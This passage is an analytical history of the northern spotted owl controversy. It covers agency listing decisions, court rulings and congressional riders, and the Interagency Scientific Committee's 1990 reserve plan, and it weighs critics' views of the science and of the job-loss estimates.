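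The Service had to decide whether the owl was endangered, meaning in danger of extinction, or threatened, meaning likely to become endangered in the foreseeable future. Five years earlier, in a 1982 status review, the agency's reviewers wrote that owl numbers had fallen but that a substantial population remained, so the owl was neither endangered nor threatened. They added that if logging of old growth continued at current rates, it "could become endangered in a relatively short time". This is close to the legal definition of a threatened species, which uses "likely" instead of "could". Judge Helen Frye quoted the review at length in *Portland Audubon Soc. v. Lujan* (1989), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon.

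For the 1987 review, Mark Shaffer, the Service's own expert on population viability, went further and concluded that continued logging of old growth would probably drive the owl extinct in the foreseeable future, and that this was a strong reason to list it. Three other specialists in population viability, Michael Soulé, Bruce Wilcox and Daniel Goodman, reviewed his analysis. Each had some criticisms, but all agreed with his forecast. Soulé, whom Stahl had telephoned about the figure of 500 pairs, told Shaffer that he completely concurred, "problems with the data base and in the models notwithstanding".

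On 17 December 1987 the Service declined to list the owl, citing a lack of data on population trends and other biological questions. In its status review, it also cited Mark Boyce, a zoologist at the University of Wyoming, as finding that the owl had a low probability of extinction. Boyce wrote to the agency that he had concluded no such thing and would be very disappointed if a misreading of his work got in the way of preserving the owl. He thought the data were too poor to support any conclusion about the owl's viability.

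### Judge Zilly's ruling

The Fund sued, and Judge Thomas Zilly ruled against the Service on 17 November 1988. By Swedlow's account, Zilly found that the agency had cited extensive data and listed its conclusions but had not explained how the data supported them. It had set aside Shaffer's forecast without offering a credible alternative. The status review contained only one opinion that the owl was not at serious risk, and the agency had wrongly attributed that opinion to Boyce.

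Swedlow thinks Zilly misread the Service. Zilly wrote as though the Service had found that the owl currently had a viable population, when it had said it could not tell. The expert opinion on the other side came from four scientists, and Swedlow points out that one of them, Boyce, whose letter Zilly used against the Service, also thought the data were insufficient.

Swedlow is right that Zilly's evidence was thin. It consisted of one analysis and three reviews of it, and the analyst had already reviewed Lande's draft favourably. But the Service's explanation still had a gap. The Act requires a decision on the best information available, and a species can qualify as threatened because of its prospects, before anyone has measured a decline. Shaffer forecast what would happen if logging continued. The lack of owl counts made it hard to say whether the population was already falling, but it did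 not explain how the owls would survive without the forest. The agency's review also cited Boyce as saying that the risk was low, which is hard to reconcile with its decision if the only reason was that nobody knew.

### What managers removed from the status review

Congress suspected that the Reagan administration had influenced the decision and asked the General Accounting Office, its investigative agency, to look into it. The investigators reported in February 1989, three months after Zilly's ruling. As Swedlow recounts, they found that the Service's management had "substantively changed the body of scientific evidence". Managers had removed a section warning that logging would lead to the owl's extinction, along with a 29-page appendix citing other scientists who supported that conclusion. They replaced the appendix with a report by a forest industry consultant.

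Two of the three biologists on the review also told the investigators that they considered the owls on Washington's Olympic Peninsula already endangered. The regional director admitted that he had decided against listing partly because he believed top officials in the Service and the Interior Department would not accept it. Blumm adds that one official said the economic impact of a listing had been a major consideration for the agency, although the Act allows it to consider only biological evidence.

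The investigators found that managers had rewritten the team's report and that the regional director had his superiors in mind when he decided. These findings badly damage one of Swedlow's arguments for the agency, that the Service could not have spurned Shaffer's opinion because he was on the team that made the decision. They do not show that the owl was declining. The biologists' warning relied on the same small samples as everyone else's, and the fact that managers deleted it is not evidence that it was accurate.

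In June 1989, seven months after Zilly's ruling, the Service formally proposed to list the owl as threatened, and it made the listing final in June 1990. Field crews may have added some data in those seven months, but they could not have collected the years of trend data that the agency had said it was missing. This suggests that missing data had not been the main obstacle to listing.

### The listing's first effects and the critical habitat ruling

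Logging continued after the listing. The Forest Service now had to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service before selling timber, but Blumm reports that in the first months the wildlife agency let a number of sales go ahead after concluding that they would not jeopardise the owl. Many of these sales would destroy old growth that was suitable for nesting but unoccupied at the time. Lande had argued that young owls needed such empty forest to find territories. Blumm expected courts to defer to the agency on these judgments because the biology was so uncertain, much as the Fund had feared when it chose to rely on other laws.

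The Fund returned to Zilly's court over critical habitat. The Act normally requires the Service to designate critical habitat when it lists a species. If the habitat is "not determinable", the agency may take one more year, after which it must decide using the best data available. The Service had claimed this extra year. It said the owl was "overwhelmingly associated" with mature and old-growth forest, and that logging would remove much of the remaining habitat within 20 to 30 years. But the owl's range included more than seven million acres of such forest, much of it in fragments. The Service had not worked out how large the protected pieces had to be, how they should be arranged or which land should connect them.

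In February 1991 Zilly ruled that the delay was unlawful. He wrote that the Service had never said what it had done to identify critical habitat or what further information it needed. Swedlow objects, fairly, that the Service did identify the missing information in the passage Zilly quoted. An agency that knows owls live in old forest still has to work out which seven million acres to map. Zilly also held that the Service should have begun collecting the data before it listed the owl, a duty that Swedlow says Congress never spelled out.

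The Service then had to draw the map anyway, and in January 1992 it designated about 6.9 million acres. It acknowledged that agencies defined "suitable" habitat in many different ways, so existing estimates of how much there was might be misleading, and that very few new studies had added to what it knew about the owl's habitat. Another district judge, Michael Hogan, soon ruled that the Service should also have studied how the designation would affect people and other species.

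### What the Bureau of Land Management already knew

The Bureau of Land Management managed about 2.4 million acres in western Oregon, which held roughly a fifth of the remaining old growth. Between 1979 and 1983 it adopted ten-year timber plans for this land, with impact statements that openly acknowledged the expected harm to owls. Under the Jackson and Klamath plan, the Bureau would protect eight pairs, each with 300 acres of old growth where available and 900 acres of other land, half of it under forest at least 30 years old. Its planners thought that other owls would probably disappear wherever loggers removed their habitat. They expected the old growth on the most intensively managed land to be gone by 2018, but judged that the species would be "only moderately affected".

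By 1986 environmental groups were asking the Bureau to reconsider that judgment, citing Lande's paper, the Dawson report, the Forest Service's draft impact statement, the 1982 status review and analyses by the Bureau's own biologists. In February 1987 the Bureau replied that the new information was too preliminary. It also calculated that in five of its seven planning areas, more owl sites would remain in October 1990 than the old impact statements had predicted. The other two areas might already have fewer than predicted, but the planned sales would not reduce the number further. The sales would remove no more than 9 percent of the Bureau's 913,000 acres of unsold old growth and mature timber by that date.

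The Bureau used these figures to compare the number of owl sites with its own earlier forecasts. That comparison did not address the new research by Lande and the Dawson panel, who questioned whether the owl could survive the losses in those forecasts. Under Lande's formula, if owls occupied 44 percent of their habitat, removing 9 percent of the habitat would eventually eliminate about a fifth of the pairs. This is only a rough illustration, because Lande fitted the formula to the national forests and not to the Bureau's land, but it shows how a plan could go exactly as predicted and still do more harm than the Bureau had expected.

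The Fund sued in October 1987, arguing mainly that the Bureau had broken the National Environmental Policy Act by refusing to prepare a supplemental impact statement.

### Boyce against Orians and Lande

Judge Frye heard the case in Portland. In 1989 she held what she called "an extensive evidentiary hearing" on whether the new information was accurate. The Fund's experts were Lande, the zoologist Gordon Orians of the University of Washington, and Alan Franklin, a wildlife scientist with long experience of spotted owls. (He is not the Ian Franklin of the genetic rule.) The Bureau called several of its own biologists. Boyce testified for the Northwest Forest Resource Council, a timber industry group that had joined the case.

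Orians said the best analyses of the owl's viability had shown that its population replenished itself less easily as its habitat became fragmented. More young owls would die, and the survivors would have more trouble finding vacant territories and use more energy in the search. Boyce replied that Orians was describing "the results of assumptions built into mathematical models". He knew of no observations showing that fragmentation caused any of these problems, in spotted owls or in any other bird.

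Boyce also doubted that anyone had shown a decline. In an affidavit, he wrote that loggers were destroying 1.5 percent of nest sites a year, but that nobody knew what happened to the owls that had used them. He added that surveys were inadequate and that the estimates of survival and reproduction came from small samples.

He was right about the models. Lande assumed in his equations that young owls have more trouble finding a territory in sparser forest, so his results are not evidence that they do. The Bureau's biologists had tried to find out by fitting young owls with radio transmitters. The birds travelled an average of 15 to 28 miles, and some went as far as 62. Nearly all of them died or disappeared, and the biologists acknowledged that the transmitters might have killed some.

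A year after the hearing, Thomas and colleagues reported that they had found no relation between forest fragmentation and how far young owls moved or how many days they survived. The result favoured Boyce, who had said that this kind of test was missing. It did not settle the matter, because a young owl can survive for many days without finding a territory and a mate.

In both disputes, Boyce held that the data were too weak to show whether the owl was safe or in danger. In Seattle this hurt the agency, which had cited him as reassurance, but in Portland it helped the timber industry, which wanted the plaintiffs' evidence thrown out.

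### Why Frye relied on the Bureau's own reports

Both the Fund and the Bureau had asked for summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial. A judge may grant it only if no fact that matters to the outcome is genuinely disputed, and must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing the request. Boyce's testimony made it hard to treat Lande's paper as undisputed. The timber groups had also asked to investigate the accuracy of Lande's 1985 draft before Frye ruled.

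Frye avoided the problem by writing that she had not relied "in any material way" on Lande's paper, which Stahl had gone to great trouble to get so that a judge could use it. She said she had relied primarily on the Bureau's reports, which nobody had asked to investigate. It is much harder for an agency to dismiss a warning as speculation when the warning comes from its own staff.

The Bureau's biologists had written that the loss and fragmentation of old growth appeared to be the main causes of the owl's decline. They also mentioned other possible causes, including great horned owls, which prey on spotted owls, and barred owls, which were displacing them in some places. The biologists' counts suggested a decline of 1 to 4 percent a year, depending on the state, but they called the data weak because the amount of survey work had varied from year to year. They had no reliable figures for life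 expectancy, survival or age at first breeding.

The reports were not wholly independent of the modelling either. Swedlow notes that the last report included all the reasons that Orians and Lande had given and Boyce had disputed. The Bureau's biologists may have reached these views from their own fieldwork, or they may have been repeating the theory. If they were repeating it, Frye had set aside Lande's paper and then accepted its argument from the biologists.

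In May 1989 Frye concluded that the Bureau had acted arbitrarily, because it had not addressed how large a population the owl needed or how fragmentation would affect its long-term survival. She called the new information on these points significant and "probably accurate". Swedlow reasonably objects that, given Boyce's testimony, she could not properly call it accurate without a trial. She had stronger grounds for calling it significant, since the Bureau's own biologists took the threat seriously and its impact statements had assumed only a moderate effect on the species.

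New information about owls did not automatically require a new review. Two weeks earlier, the same court had ruled that the Bureau did not have to supplement its impact statement after nesting owls were discovered in an old-growth timber area, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Headwaters, Inc. v. BLM* (1989). The two rulings may be consistent. The Bureau's plans had already assumed that some nesting owls would be lost, so finding another nest changed little, whereas evidence that the species could not withstand such losses would undermine the plans.

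Frye's criticism of the Bureau had no immediate effect, however, because she ruled that Congress had barred the claim.

### Section 314

Two months after the Fund sued the Bureau, Congress passed a spending law with a rider, a provision added to a bill that lawmakers need to pass for other reasons. The rider, Section 314, barred anyone from challenging an existing Bureau plan solely because it did not incorporate information that had become available after the plan was complete. This was almost exactly the Fund's argument. According to the legislative history on which Frye relied, the sponsors had intended to stop this particular lawsuit.

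But Section 314 also allowed challenges to "particular activities" under the plans, and the Fund was trying to stop several hundred timber sales near known owl sites. Frye dismissed the case in April 1988. In January 1989 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, told her to reconsider whether the Fund was challenging the plans or the sales. After the hearing, she decided in May that the Fund was challenging the plans.

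The Ninth Circuit agreed with her that September, in an opinion reproduced in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Portland Audubon Society v. Lujan* (1989). The Fund pointed out that it was challenging fewer than 30 percent of the planned sales. The government replied that stopping that many would make the harvest targets impossible to meet. The judges thought both arguments missed the issue, which was the nature of the complaint. The Fund was complaining about the decision to log old forest at the owls' expense, which the Bureau had made knowingly in the plans. The Bureau's earlier candour about the harm therefore helped its case. However, the judges revived the Fund's claims under other laws, which Frye had dismissed as too late.

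### Section 318 and the Supreme Court

By then the Forest Service was in court too. In March 1989 a judge in Seattle had temporarily blocked a large group of its timber sales (135 by Blumm's count, 163 by the Supreme Court's). Oregon's members of Congress brought environmentalists, the timber industry and government officials together for a "timber summit" in June, but it produced no agreement. In October, Congress passed a second and more ambitious rider, Section 318, known as the Northwest Timber Compromise.

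For one year, Section 318 required the Forest Service and the Bureau to offer specified amounts of timber for sale. In return, it prohibited new sales in designated owl areas. In national forests, these areas ranged from 1,250 acres each in the Klamath Mountains to 3,200 acres each on the Olympic Peninsula. The Bureau had to avoid new sales in 110 areas it had already agreed with Oregon to protect, and it had to add 12 more protected areas. The rider also provided for a committee of scientists to write a new plan for the owl.

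In the rider's most contentious sentence, Congress named the pending lawsuits by title and case number and declared that managing the forests according to the new restrictions was "adequate consideration" for meeting the environmental laws on which those suits relied. The Fund argued that this was unconstitutional. Congress may change a law while a case is in progress, but under an 1872 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Klein*, it may not tell a court how to apply the existing law. Both trial judges upheld the rider, but the Ninth Circuit struck it down in September 1990, holding that Congress had told the courts what to find without changing the environmental laws.

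The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Robertson v. Seattle Audubon Society* (1992). Justice Clarence Thomas explained the rider using the Migratory Bird Treaty Act, one of the laws in the lawsuits. Before Section 318, a court would have had to decide whether logging would "kill" or "take" any spotted owls. Under the rider, an agency could also comply by keeping its timber sales out of the designated areas, whether or not owls died, but a court still had to check whether it had done so. Thomas concluded that Congress had changed the law, had left the courts to apply the new version, and had mentioned the lawsuits only to identify which legal requirements it was changing.

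The Court's reading shows how Congress could get around the scientific dispute. Under the rider, a court could use a map to check whether a timber sale fell inside a designated area, instead of relying on experts, field data and models to decide whether a logging plan would leave a viable owl population. This made Lande's argument irrelevant to those sales without Congress having to say he was wrong.

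The decision came too late to affect much. Section 318 had expired in September 1990, and only 16 Forest Service sales offered while it was in force were still in dispute. In *Ancient Forests and the Supreme Court*, Blumm was more concerned about the precedent. He thought the justices had given Congress a blank check to change environmental law through spending riders, and had shown no interest in whether legislators were well informed when they did so.

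### Frye's rulings of 1992

Congress had renewed Section 314 each year until 1990 and then let it lapse. Frye thought the bar would remain in place until the Bureau finished its new plans. In December 1991 the Ninth Circuit ruled that it had expired, so the Fund could revive its original claim. In February 1992 Frye temporarily halted the Bureau's timber sales in owl habitat. In June, more than four and a half years after the Fund filed the case, she ruled that the Bureau should have prepared a supplemental impact statement.

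The Bureau accepted that some responsible experts thought its system of owl areas was inadequate and that any further loss of habitat could severely harm the owl's chances of survival. But it said that other qualified experts disagreed, and argued that the dispute had to go to trial. Frye answered that it was not her job to "evaluate or discount the opinions of responsible experts". She wrote that the Bureau had a duty to examine the new information and let the public comment on it, whichever experts she believed.

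Swedlow accuses her of changing the subject. The legal question was whether the new information was significant enough to require a supplement, and he thinks she should have held a trial to decide it. He has a point, because she could not leave that question to the agency. But the Bureau's own concession largely answered it. An impact statement is supposed to tell the public about serious risks, including those on which experts disagree, so information can be significant before anyone knows whether it is correct. If the Bureau had needed to review only settled science, it could have delayed the review for as long as experts disagreed.

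### Did the judges turn assumptions into facts?

More broadly, Swedlow charges that judges treated the modellers' assumptions as established facts about the owl. His best evidence comes from the Ninth Circuit. In January 1989, before Frye held her hearing, the appeals judges wrote that it was "no secret" that the owl disappears when logging destroys its habitat. That was hardly controversial as a description of what happens in a clear-cut. But in 1993, when they upheld Frye's ruling against the Bureau, they wrote that the owl's viability was "without doubt" tied directly to the continued existence of old growth. By then, Thomas and colleagues had concluded that a forest's structure mattered more than its age, and that suitable habitat could develop 80 to 120 years after a clear-cut.

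In the 1993 opinion, Judge Mary Schroeder also overstated the Bureau's concession. The Bureau had conceded that some experts feared any further loss of habitat, but she wrote that it admitted that "experts believe" this, omitting "some" and the experts on the other side. She referred to a body of scientific evidence available by 1987 without identifying it, and cited a companion decision that relied on reports from 1990 and 1993. Swedlow goes too far when he calls this body of evidence non-existent, since Frye had listed five sources, including the Bureau's own analyses. But Schroeder's opinion does not show how weak the data were.

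The plaintiffs' side complained instead that the agencies had hidden or ignored their own biologists. Blumm wrote that the Forest Service seemed to have put its ecologists "in the closet", under political appointees who worried more about the cost of protecting forests. He added that environmentalists could often use the agency's own data against it in court. In his view, the judges were simply enforcing the law.

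The General Accounting Office's findings largely support this complaint against the Fish and Wildlife Service. The complaint against the Bureau is weaker, because its biologists' reports were in the court record and it had at least published an explanation of why it would not act. It had discounted the biologists' conclusions, but it had some grounds for doing so because they had admitted that their data were poor.

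The agencies could have mishandled the evidence even if the judges exaggerated it. In most of these rulings, the exaggeration made little difference to the result. Zilly first ordered the Service to justify its decision, and Frye faulted the Bureau for failing to study new information. Neither ruling required proof that the owl was heading for extinction.

Swedlow's charge is stronger against the injunction of February 1992, because halting the sales required Frye to weigh actual harms. She accepted that further loss of habitat would "more likely than not" hurt the owl's chances of survival, although no trial had tested that claim. She also followed a precedent that the balance of harms usually favours an injunction when environmental damage is likely enough. Frye acknowledged that her order might seem unreasonable to people whose livelihoods depended on timber and to the counties that received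 money from it. She estimated that it would delay the sales by sixty days, but the owl injunctions did not end until 1994.

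## The Interagency Scientific Committee's reserve plan, 1990

In May 1990, a month before the Fish and Wildlife Service listed the owl, the Interagency Scientific Committee, which Congress had provided for in Section 318, published its plan. It proposed replacing the Forest Service's small, scattered owl areas with large reserves, called habitat conservation areas, each with room for at least 20 pairs where possible and no more than 12 miles from the next. Most logging would stop inside the reserves. It could continue on the land between them, under a rule meant to leave enough cover for young owls to cross.

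### The members and their meetings

The heads of the Forest Service, the Bureau of Land Management, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Park Service signed an agreement in October 1989 calling for "a scientifically credible conservation strategy". Jack Ward Thomas, a Forest Service research biologist, led the six-member committee. The other members were Eric Forsman, Jared Verner and Barry Noon of the Forest Service, Charles Meslow of the Fish and Wildlife Service and Joseph Lint of the Bureau of Land Management. According to Swedlow, five of the six had experience with northern spotted owl biology, as did 12 of the 17 scientists on the wider team.

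The Dawson panel's scientists came from outside the controversy, but for this committee the government chose people who knew the owl. Two of them, Forsman and Meslow, had campaigned to protect it since the 1970s. But four of the six members worked for the agency whose timber sales the plan would reduce, so both sides could find a reason to suspect bias.

The committee's charter let representatives of the affected states, the timber industry and environmental groups observe its meetings, but the committee admitted anyone who wanted to watch or had relevant information to present. Scientists affiliated with the industry gave several presentations, and the members met industry executives. The committee also held a workshop on how foresters might grow owl habitat, and the participants wrote an appendix to the report. Even Swedlow, who considers the plan's evidence weak, calls this approach open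 and balanced.

The members tried to agree on each step before moving to the next. They had allowed for a minority report, but nobody filed one. They still disagreed about whether foresters could create owl habitat by managing younger stands, and those who doubted it wanted no further logging. The appendices included both views. According to the habitat appendix, the reserves should regrow naturally until somebody had shown that cutting could benefit owls.

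The committee treated its plan as a hypothesis. According to timber industry lawyers who later reviewed the members' sworn testimony, it proposed a strategy and then tried to disprove it with the available data. Evidence against a reserve size, for example, would be a record of populations that large dying out. If the committee found no such evidence, it kept the proposal.

### Why clusters of pairs

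The case for clusters began with the need to replace owls that die. If 90 percent of adults survive each year, a lone pair has a 19 percent chance of losing at least one member within a year, and any replacement must come from elsewhere. A cluster of 20 pairs would lose about four adults a year, but some replacements could come from neighboring territories.

The committee explored how large a cluster had to be with a computer simulation in which young owls moved within and between groups of territories. Clusters of 15 or more pairs "appeared stable". Enlarging a cluster from 5 territories to 10 made it much safer, but a further increase to 20 added much less.

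The committee acknowledged that the model's results clearly followed from its assumptions about the movements of young owls, and that little was known about those movements. Mark Boyce had made the same criticism in Portland of the models behind Gordon Orians's testimony. The committee was more confident that larger clusters would help, because field studies and theory both showed that even a small increase in size protects a population from chance deaths.

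The 1990 committee had estimates of population change from just three areas, and it trusted only two of them. A more recent simulation had much more field data. *Conservation planning for species recovery under the Endangered Species Act* compared simulated owl numbers with field estimates from eight study areas, then adjusted settings such as home range size and dispersal to bring the two closer together.

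### Twenty pairs and the island birds

The committee described the model's role as "secondary" and said it had relied mainly on field studies of the spotted owl. This was misleading about the size of the reserves. Verner conceded under oath that the committee "had no studies of owls" showing how large a reserve should be. The committee's report said that the data supported reserves for several pairs but did not identify a "best" number.

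The figure of 20 came from studies of other birds on islands off Britain and California. Researchers had followed them for forty years, and no population larger than 11 pairs had died out in that time. The committee estimated that a population of 20 on California's Channel Islands had an 85 percent chance of lasting a century. Populations of 15 to 20 did considerably better in Britain, where the islands are closer to the mainland and new birds can arrive before the last residents die. The committee thought spotted owls in a forest were more like the British birds.

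Swedlow describes the island populations as 15 to 20 birds, but the committee's reserves were for 20 pairs. If he has the units right, a full reserve would hold at least twice as many adults as the populations it was modelled on.

Noon estimated from the island records that a population needed 20 pairs to survive for 50 years. This may have been too many, for two reasons. Noon treated each reserve as isolated, although the committee expected owls from other reserves to recolonise any that emptied. Noon also assumed that each extra pair adds the same amount to a population's survival time. Boyce testified that each pair probably adds more than the one before. If so, a straight line drawn through the records of small populations would underestimate how long 20 pairs could last.

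But the island comparison could also make the owls look safer than they were. An island's birds may have lived with roughly the same amount of habitat for centuries, while many of the proposed reserves contained clear-cuts that would take decades to grow into usable habitat. Until then, a reserve planned for 20 pairs might hold far fewer.

### Twelve miles

The committee set the maximum distance between reserves by agreement among its members, "because we know of no objective criteria for setting such a distance". They drew on radio tracking, which showed that about 67 percent of the young owls that left home had travelled at least 12 miles and so could in principle reach a reserve that far away.

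None of the members could explain why 67 percent of owls should be able to cover the distance between reserves. A higher percentage would have put the reserves closer together, and a lower one would have allowed wider gaps. The committee could use the tracking data to estimate how many owls would manage a given distance, but not how many needed to. That depends on how many young owls survive the journey and how often a territory becomes vacant, and the committee knew little about either.

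A young owl also has to fly in the right direction. Suppose a round reserve is 16 miles across and its nearest edge is 12 miles away. It takes up about an eighth of the horizon, so about seven out of eight owls that leave in a random direction will miss it. They may find another reserve, but until they do, they have to live in the forest in between.

### The 50-11-40 rule

For this land, the committee proposed what became known as the 50-11-40 rule. In every quarter township, a block of nine square miles (5,760 acres), at least 50 percent of the land had to carry trees averaging 11 inches or more in diameter, with a canopy covering at least 40 percent of the sky. Loggers could cut the rest, as long as at least 2,880 acres of fairly young forest remained in each block at any one time.

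Committee members admitted in their depositions that they did not know what kind of forest young owls needed for travelling and that all three numbers were professional judgments. Verner testified that Forest Service foresters had told the committee the agency's existing practices would produce roughly these conditions. Thomas and Forsman said the committee still wanted a rule to hold the agency to those practices, because it feared the agency would make up for the timber it lost in the reserves by logging more heavily between them.

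The 50 percent threshold was a sensible precaution, but it was based on the Forest Service's existing practice rather than on how owls behaved. The committee had some evidence that this practice was good enough, because fragmentation had made no measurable difference to the young owls in the tracking studies. It therefore had no reason to demand more forest than the agency already kept, but the studies did not show that owls would be safe at exactly 50 percent.

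### How much land the reserves covered

Swedlow gives the reserves six million acres in one place and almost seven million in another. The lower figure is more likely to be right. When the Fish and Wildlife Service designated 6.9 million acres of critical habitat in 1992, it said this was nearly 900,000 acres more than the reserve network, which leaves about six million for the reserves. *Labor Market Impacts of Land Protection* (Ferris and Frank 2025) also gives 6.9 million acres for the critical habitat, so Swedlow's higher figure may belong to that later designation. The Service counted only land that was not already protected, and any parks or wilderness inside the reserves would add to that total. The committee estimated that another 12 to 15 million acres lay between the reserves.

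Even with this much land, the committee assumed that the owl population would fall by 50 percent, as Judge Thomas Zilly noted in 1991. That was twice the decline the Dawson panel would have accepted. Pairs outside the reserves could lose their nesting forest, but the committee was counting on the remaining owls being better able to replace each other.

### Was the owl declining?

In three areas where field crews had measured survival and reproduction, owl populations were declining by an estimated 2.5, 5.3 and 14.1 percent a year. The committee warned against using these rates to predict future numbers or to work out how many owls there had once been. It argued that lambda, the annual rate of population change, described only the study period, and that no natural population would keep changing at a fixed rate for long. The table shows the results of projecting the rates despite this warning.

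| Yearly decline | Years for the population to halve | Size 20 years earlier, compared with now | Share left after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 27 | 1.7 times | 28% |
| 5.3% | 13 | 3 times | 7% |
| 14.1% | 5 | 21 times | 0.05% |

Swedlow says these were the same huge rates that the Dawson panel had called absurd. The comparison is fair only for the highest of them, because the rates the panel mocked amount to a decline of about 17 percent a year. A decline of 5.3 percent a year implies that there were three times as many owls 20 years earlier, which is a lot but not absurd.

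He makes a stronger point when he notes that the committee considered only two of the three studies reliable and that the one it distrusted had the smallest estimated decline. He does not say what was wrong with that study. Excluding it made the evidence look more alarming, although all three estimates showed a decline.

A harder problem was that loggers were removing owl habitat in the study areas at the same time. Owl numbers should fall as habitat disappears, whether or not the population will eventually die out. The committee acknowledged that it would be very difficult to tell a collapsing population from one that would level off once the logging stopped. Counts from the 1980s therefore could not show whether the reserves would be large enough.

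### Forest structure and age

Because the population data were so uncertain, the committee relied heavily on evidence of forest loss. It estimated that owl habitat had shrunk by about 60 percent since 1800, from 17.5 million acres to about 7.1 million, and that another 1 to 2 percent was disappearing each year.

According to Swedlow, the committee undermined its own figures. The figures covered forest at least 200 years old, but the committee concluded in its report that structure was "of overriding importance" and that age was probably not the best test. In parts of Oregon and Washington, owls used stands only 50 to 80 years old, usually where some large trees had survived an earlier fire, storm or round of logging. Some owls were breeding successfully 60 to 80 years after the disturbance. Swedlow concludes that the committee had shown a decline in old growth but had not shown one in suitable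 habitat.

How much this matters depends on when loggers cut the old forest, since the committee estimated that a clear-cut needed 80 to 120 years to become suitable habitat again. The report's main text said that most of the loss had happened in the last 50 years, in which case hardly any of that land could have recovered by 1990. An appendix put the period at 90 years, which would have been long enough for some of the earliest clear-cuts to grow back. The true amount of habitat was probably somewhat higher than 7.1 million acres, but regrowth could not have made up for most of the loss.

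The committee's report described the features of suitable habitat in detail, including a canopy covering 60 to 80 percent of the sky, trees more than 30 inches across, many of them deformed or with cavities, and enough open space below for an owl to fly. Its glossary, however, defined the term circularly, as forest with the right features to meet some or all of the owl's needs. Swedlow also complains that the committee never specified what it meant by suitable habitat, but he later calls the report's description a "very detailed definition".

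The finding about structure gave the timber industry some hope. The committee thought some kinds of timber sale might eventually be possible inside the reserves if foresters could produce layered canopies and leave large trees and logs in place. In its appendix on habitat, the committee even hoped that such methods would make the reserves unnecessary in the long run.

### "A façade of science"

Neither side liked the plan. Marcot and Thomas recall that timber groups protested that the committee had greatly exaggerated the owl's need for old growth and that the plan would bring social and economic chaos. The committee published a summary of the plan in the *Journal of Forestry* in February 1991, and the same issue carried an article explaining why the strategy was "flawed".

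The most searching attack came that year from a law firm working for the Northwest Forest Resource Council and an association of Oregon counties. Its report, *A Façade of Science*, used the committee members' depositions to argue that every part of the plan rested mainly on professional judgment. The lawyers objected mainly to how the committee had tested its hypothesis. Almost no reliable data existed on the owl's birth rate, death rate or lifespan, so little could have contradicted the plan. The same data would not have disproved a plan with much smaller reserves set much further apart.

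Forty years without an observed extinction is weak evidence that island populations are safe, unless the record covers many populations. Suppose each population has an 85 percent chance of lasting a century, the committee's estimate for the Channel Islands. Each then has about a 6 percent chance of dying out within 40 years, and researchers who watch ten of them for that long have a roughly even chance of seeing no extinctions.

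But the lawyers overstated their case on reserve size. No island population above 11 pairs had died out, and in the simulation, clusters of 5 territories did much worse than clusters of 10. Both results were evidence against very small reserves, though neither could distinguish 15 pairs from 20. The objection is much stronger against the 12-mile limit and the 50-11-40 rule, for which the committee had no comparable test.

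Swedlow thinks the plan was hard to distinguish from the unsupported claims of expertise that judges had criticised agencies for making, and he doubts it could have met the legal requirement of a rational basis. That seems too harsh. The committee disclosed that it had chosen the spacing by consensus and explained that its model depended on assumptions about young owls. The Fish and Wildlife Service had given Zilly much less explanation when it refused to list the owl. Still, the committee wrote in its summary that knowledge of the owl was "extensive and impressive" and that inadequate knowledge could not justify delay. Someone who read only the summary would not have guessed how little evidence supported the numbers.

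The lawyers wanted politicians and officials to examine each part of the plan instead of deferring to its scientific reputation, but they did not claim that the plan was wrong. Much of the disagreement was about the burden of proof. Before giving up the timber, the industry wanted evidence that the owl needed reserves this large. The committee was unwilling to wait for better data while loggers cut forest that would take a century to replace.

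### The environmental groups' objections

Environmental organisations called the plan reckless because it did not protect all the remaining old growth. Nine of them wrote to the secretaries of agriculture and the interior that the plan could not withstand "any further balancing or compromise" and should be strengthened. The National Audubon Society complained in a separate letter that economic and political considerations had skewed the recommendations.

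The committee's own forecasts gave the plan's critics some support. The committee was prepared to lose half the owls, and in three of its four regions of northern California, it rated the population's prospects over the next fifty years as only "low" or "moderate". If the simulation overestimated how easily young owls found new territories, the remaining half might not be secure either, and by then loggers would have cut much of the forest outside the reserves.

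Thomas and Verner came close to conceding the Audubon Society's other point in a 1992 paper. They wrote that political, economic, social and legal pressures had always shaped plans for the owl, including the committee's. They were answering people who demanded more "balance" between owls and timber, and they replied that the plan already contained it. This was a reasonable defence against the industry, but it confirmed what the environmental groups suspected. No purely biological plan was possible, because the members had to decide for themselves how much risk was acceptable.

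The committee met again in 1991 to write a set of questions and answers because it felt that critics were misrepresenting its work. It sent the document to state and federal officials who were considering changes to the Endangered Species Act and the viability regulation. The Wildlife Society and the Society for Conservation Biology gave committee members awards for the quality of their work. The awards show that other biologists thought highly of the plan, but it would take decades to test whether the reserves worked. In the meantime, the courts took up the question of whether the plan would work in the case that led to Judge William Dwyer's injunctions.

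### How many jobs?

Outside the scientific journals, the argument was mostly about jobs. *Time* magazine put the controversy on its cover in 1990 as "owls vs. man". Marcot and Thomas count at least thirteen economic analyses between 1990 and 1992, seven of them in the first year, not counting those in federal planning documents. Most estimated the plan's effects on the timber industry and the towns that depended on it. Their estimates of job losses ranged from several thousand to many tens of thousands.

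A range this wide can come from a few choices about what to count. Suppose, using invented figures, that the plan reduces logging by 1 billion board feet a year and that each million board feet supports eight jobs in the woods and mills, for a total of 8,000 jobs. If each of those jobs supports another in local shops and services, the total is 16,000. An economist who thinks loggers would have cut more without the plan, making the reduction 2 billion board feet, gets 32,000. Two careful analysts could therefore agree about the owls and still produce job estimates that differ by a factor of four.

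Many of the actual analyses ignored such secondary effects, and most also left out possible gains. Marcot and Thomas mention growth in recreation and the hundreds of biologists and other specialists whom agencies eventually hired to survey owls and study their habitat. Those jobs would have done little for a laid-off mill worker, since they required different training and were often in different places. Thomas had led the committee, so he was not a neutral judge of forecasts that made its plan look ruinous, but his complaint that they concentrated on short-term losses is consistent with the questions most of them were meant to answer.

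Timber employment fell sharply in the 1990s, and many people blamed the owl. Ferris (2010) wrote in *Environmental Regulation and Labor Demand* that protecting the owl had potentially the largest localised effect on jobs of any US environmental regulation. The fall alone cannot show how large that effect was, because mills were also closing for other reasons, including new machinery that needed fewer workers.

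## Judge Dwyer's injunctions and the dispute over the rate of decline, 1991 to 1993

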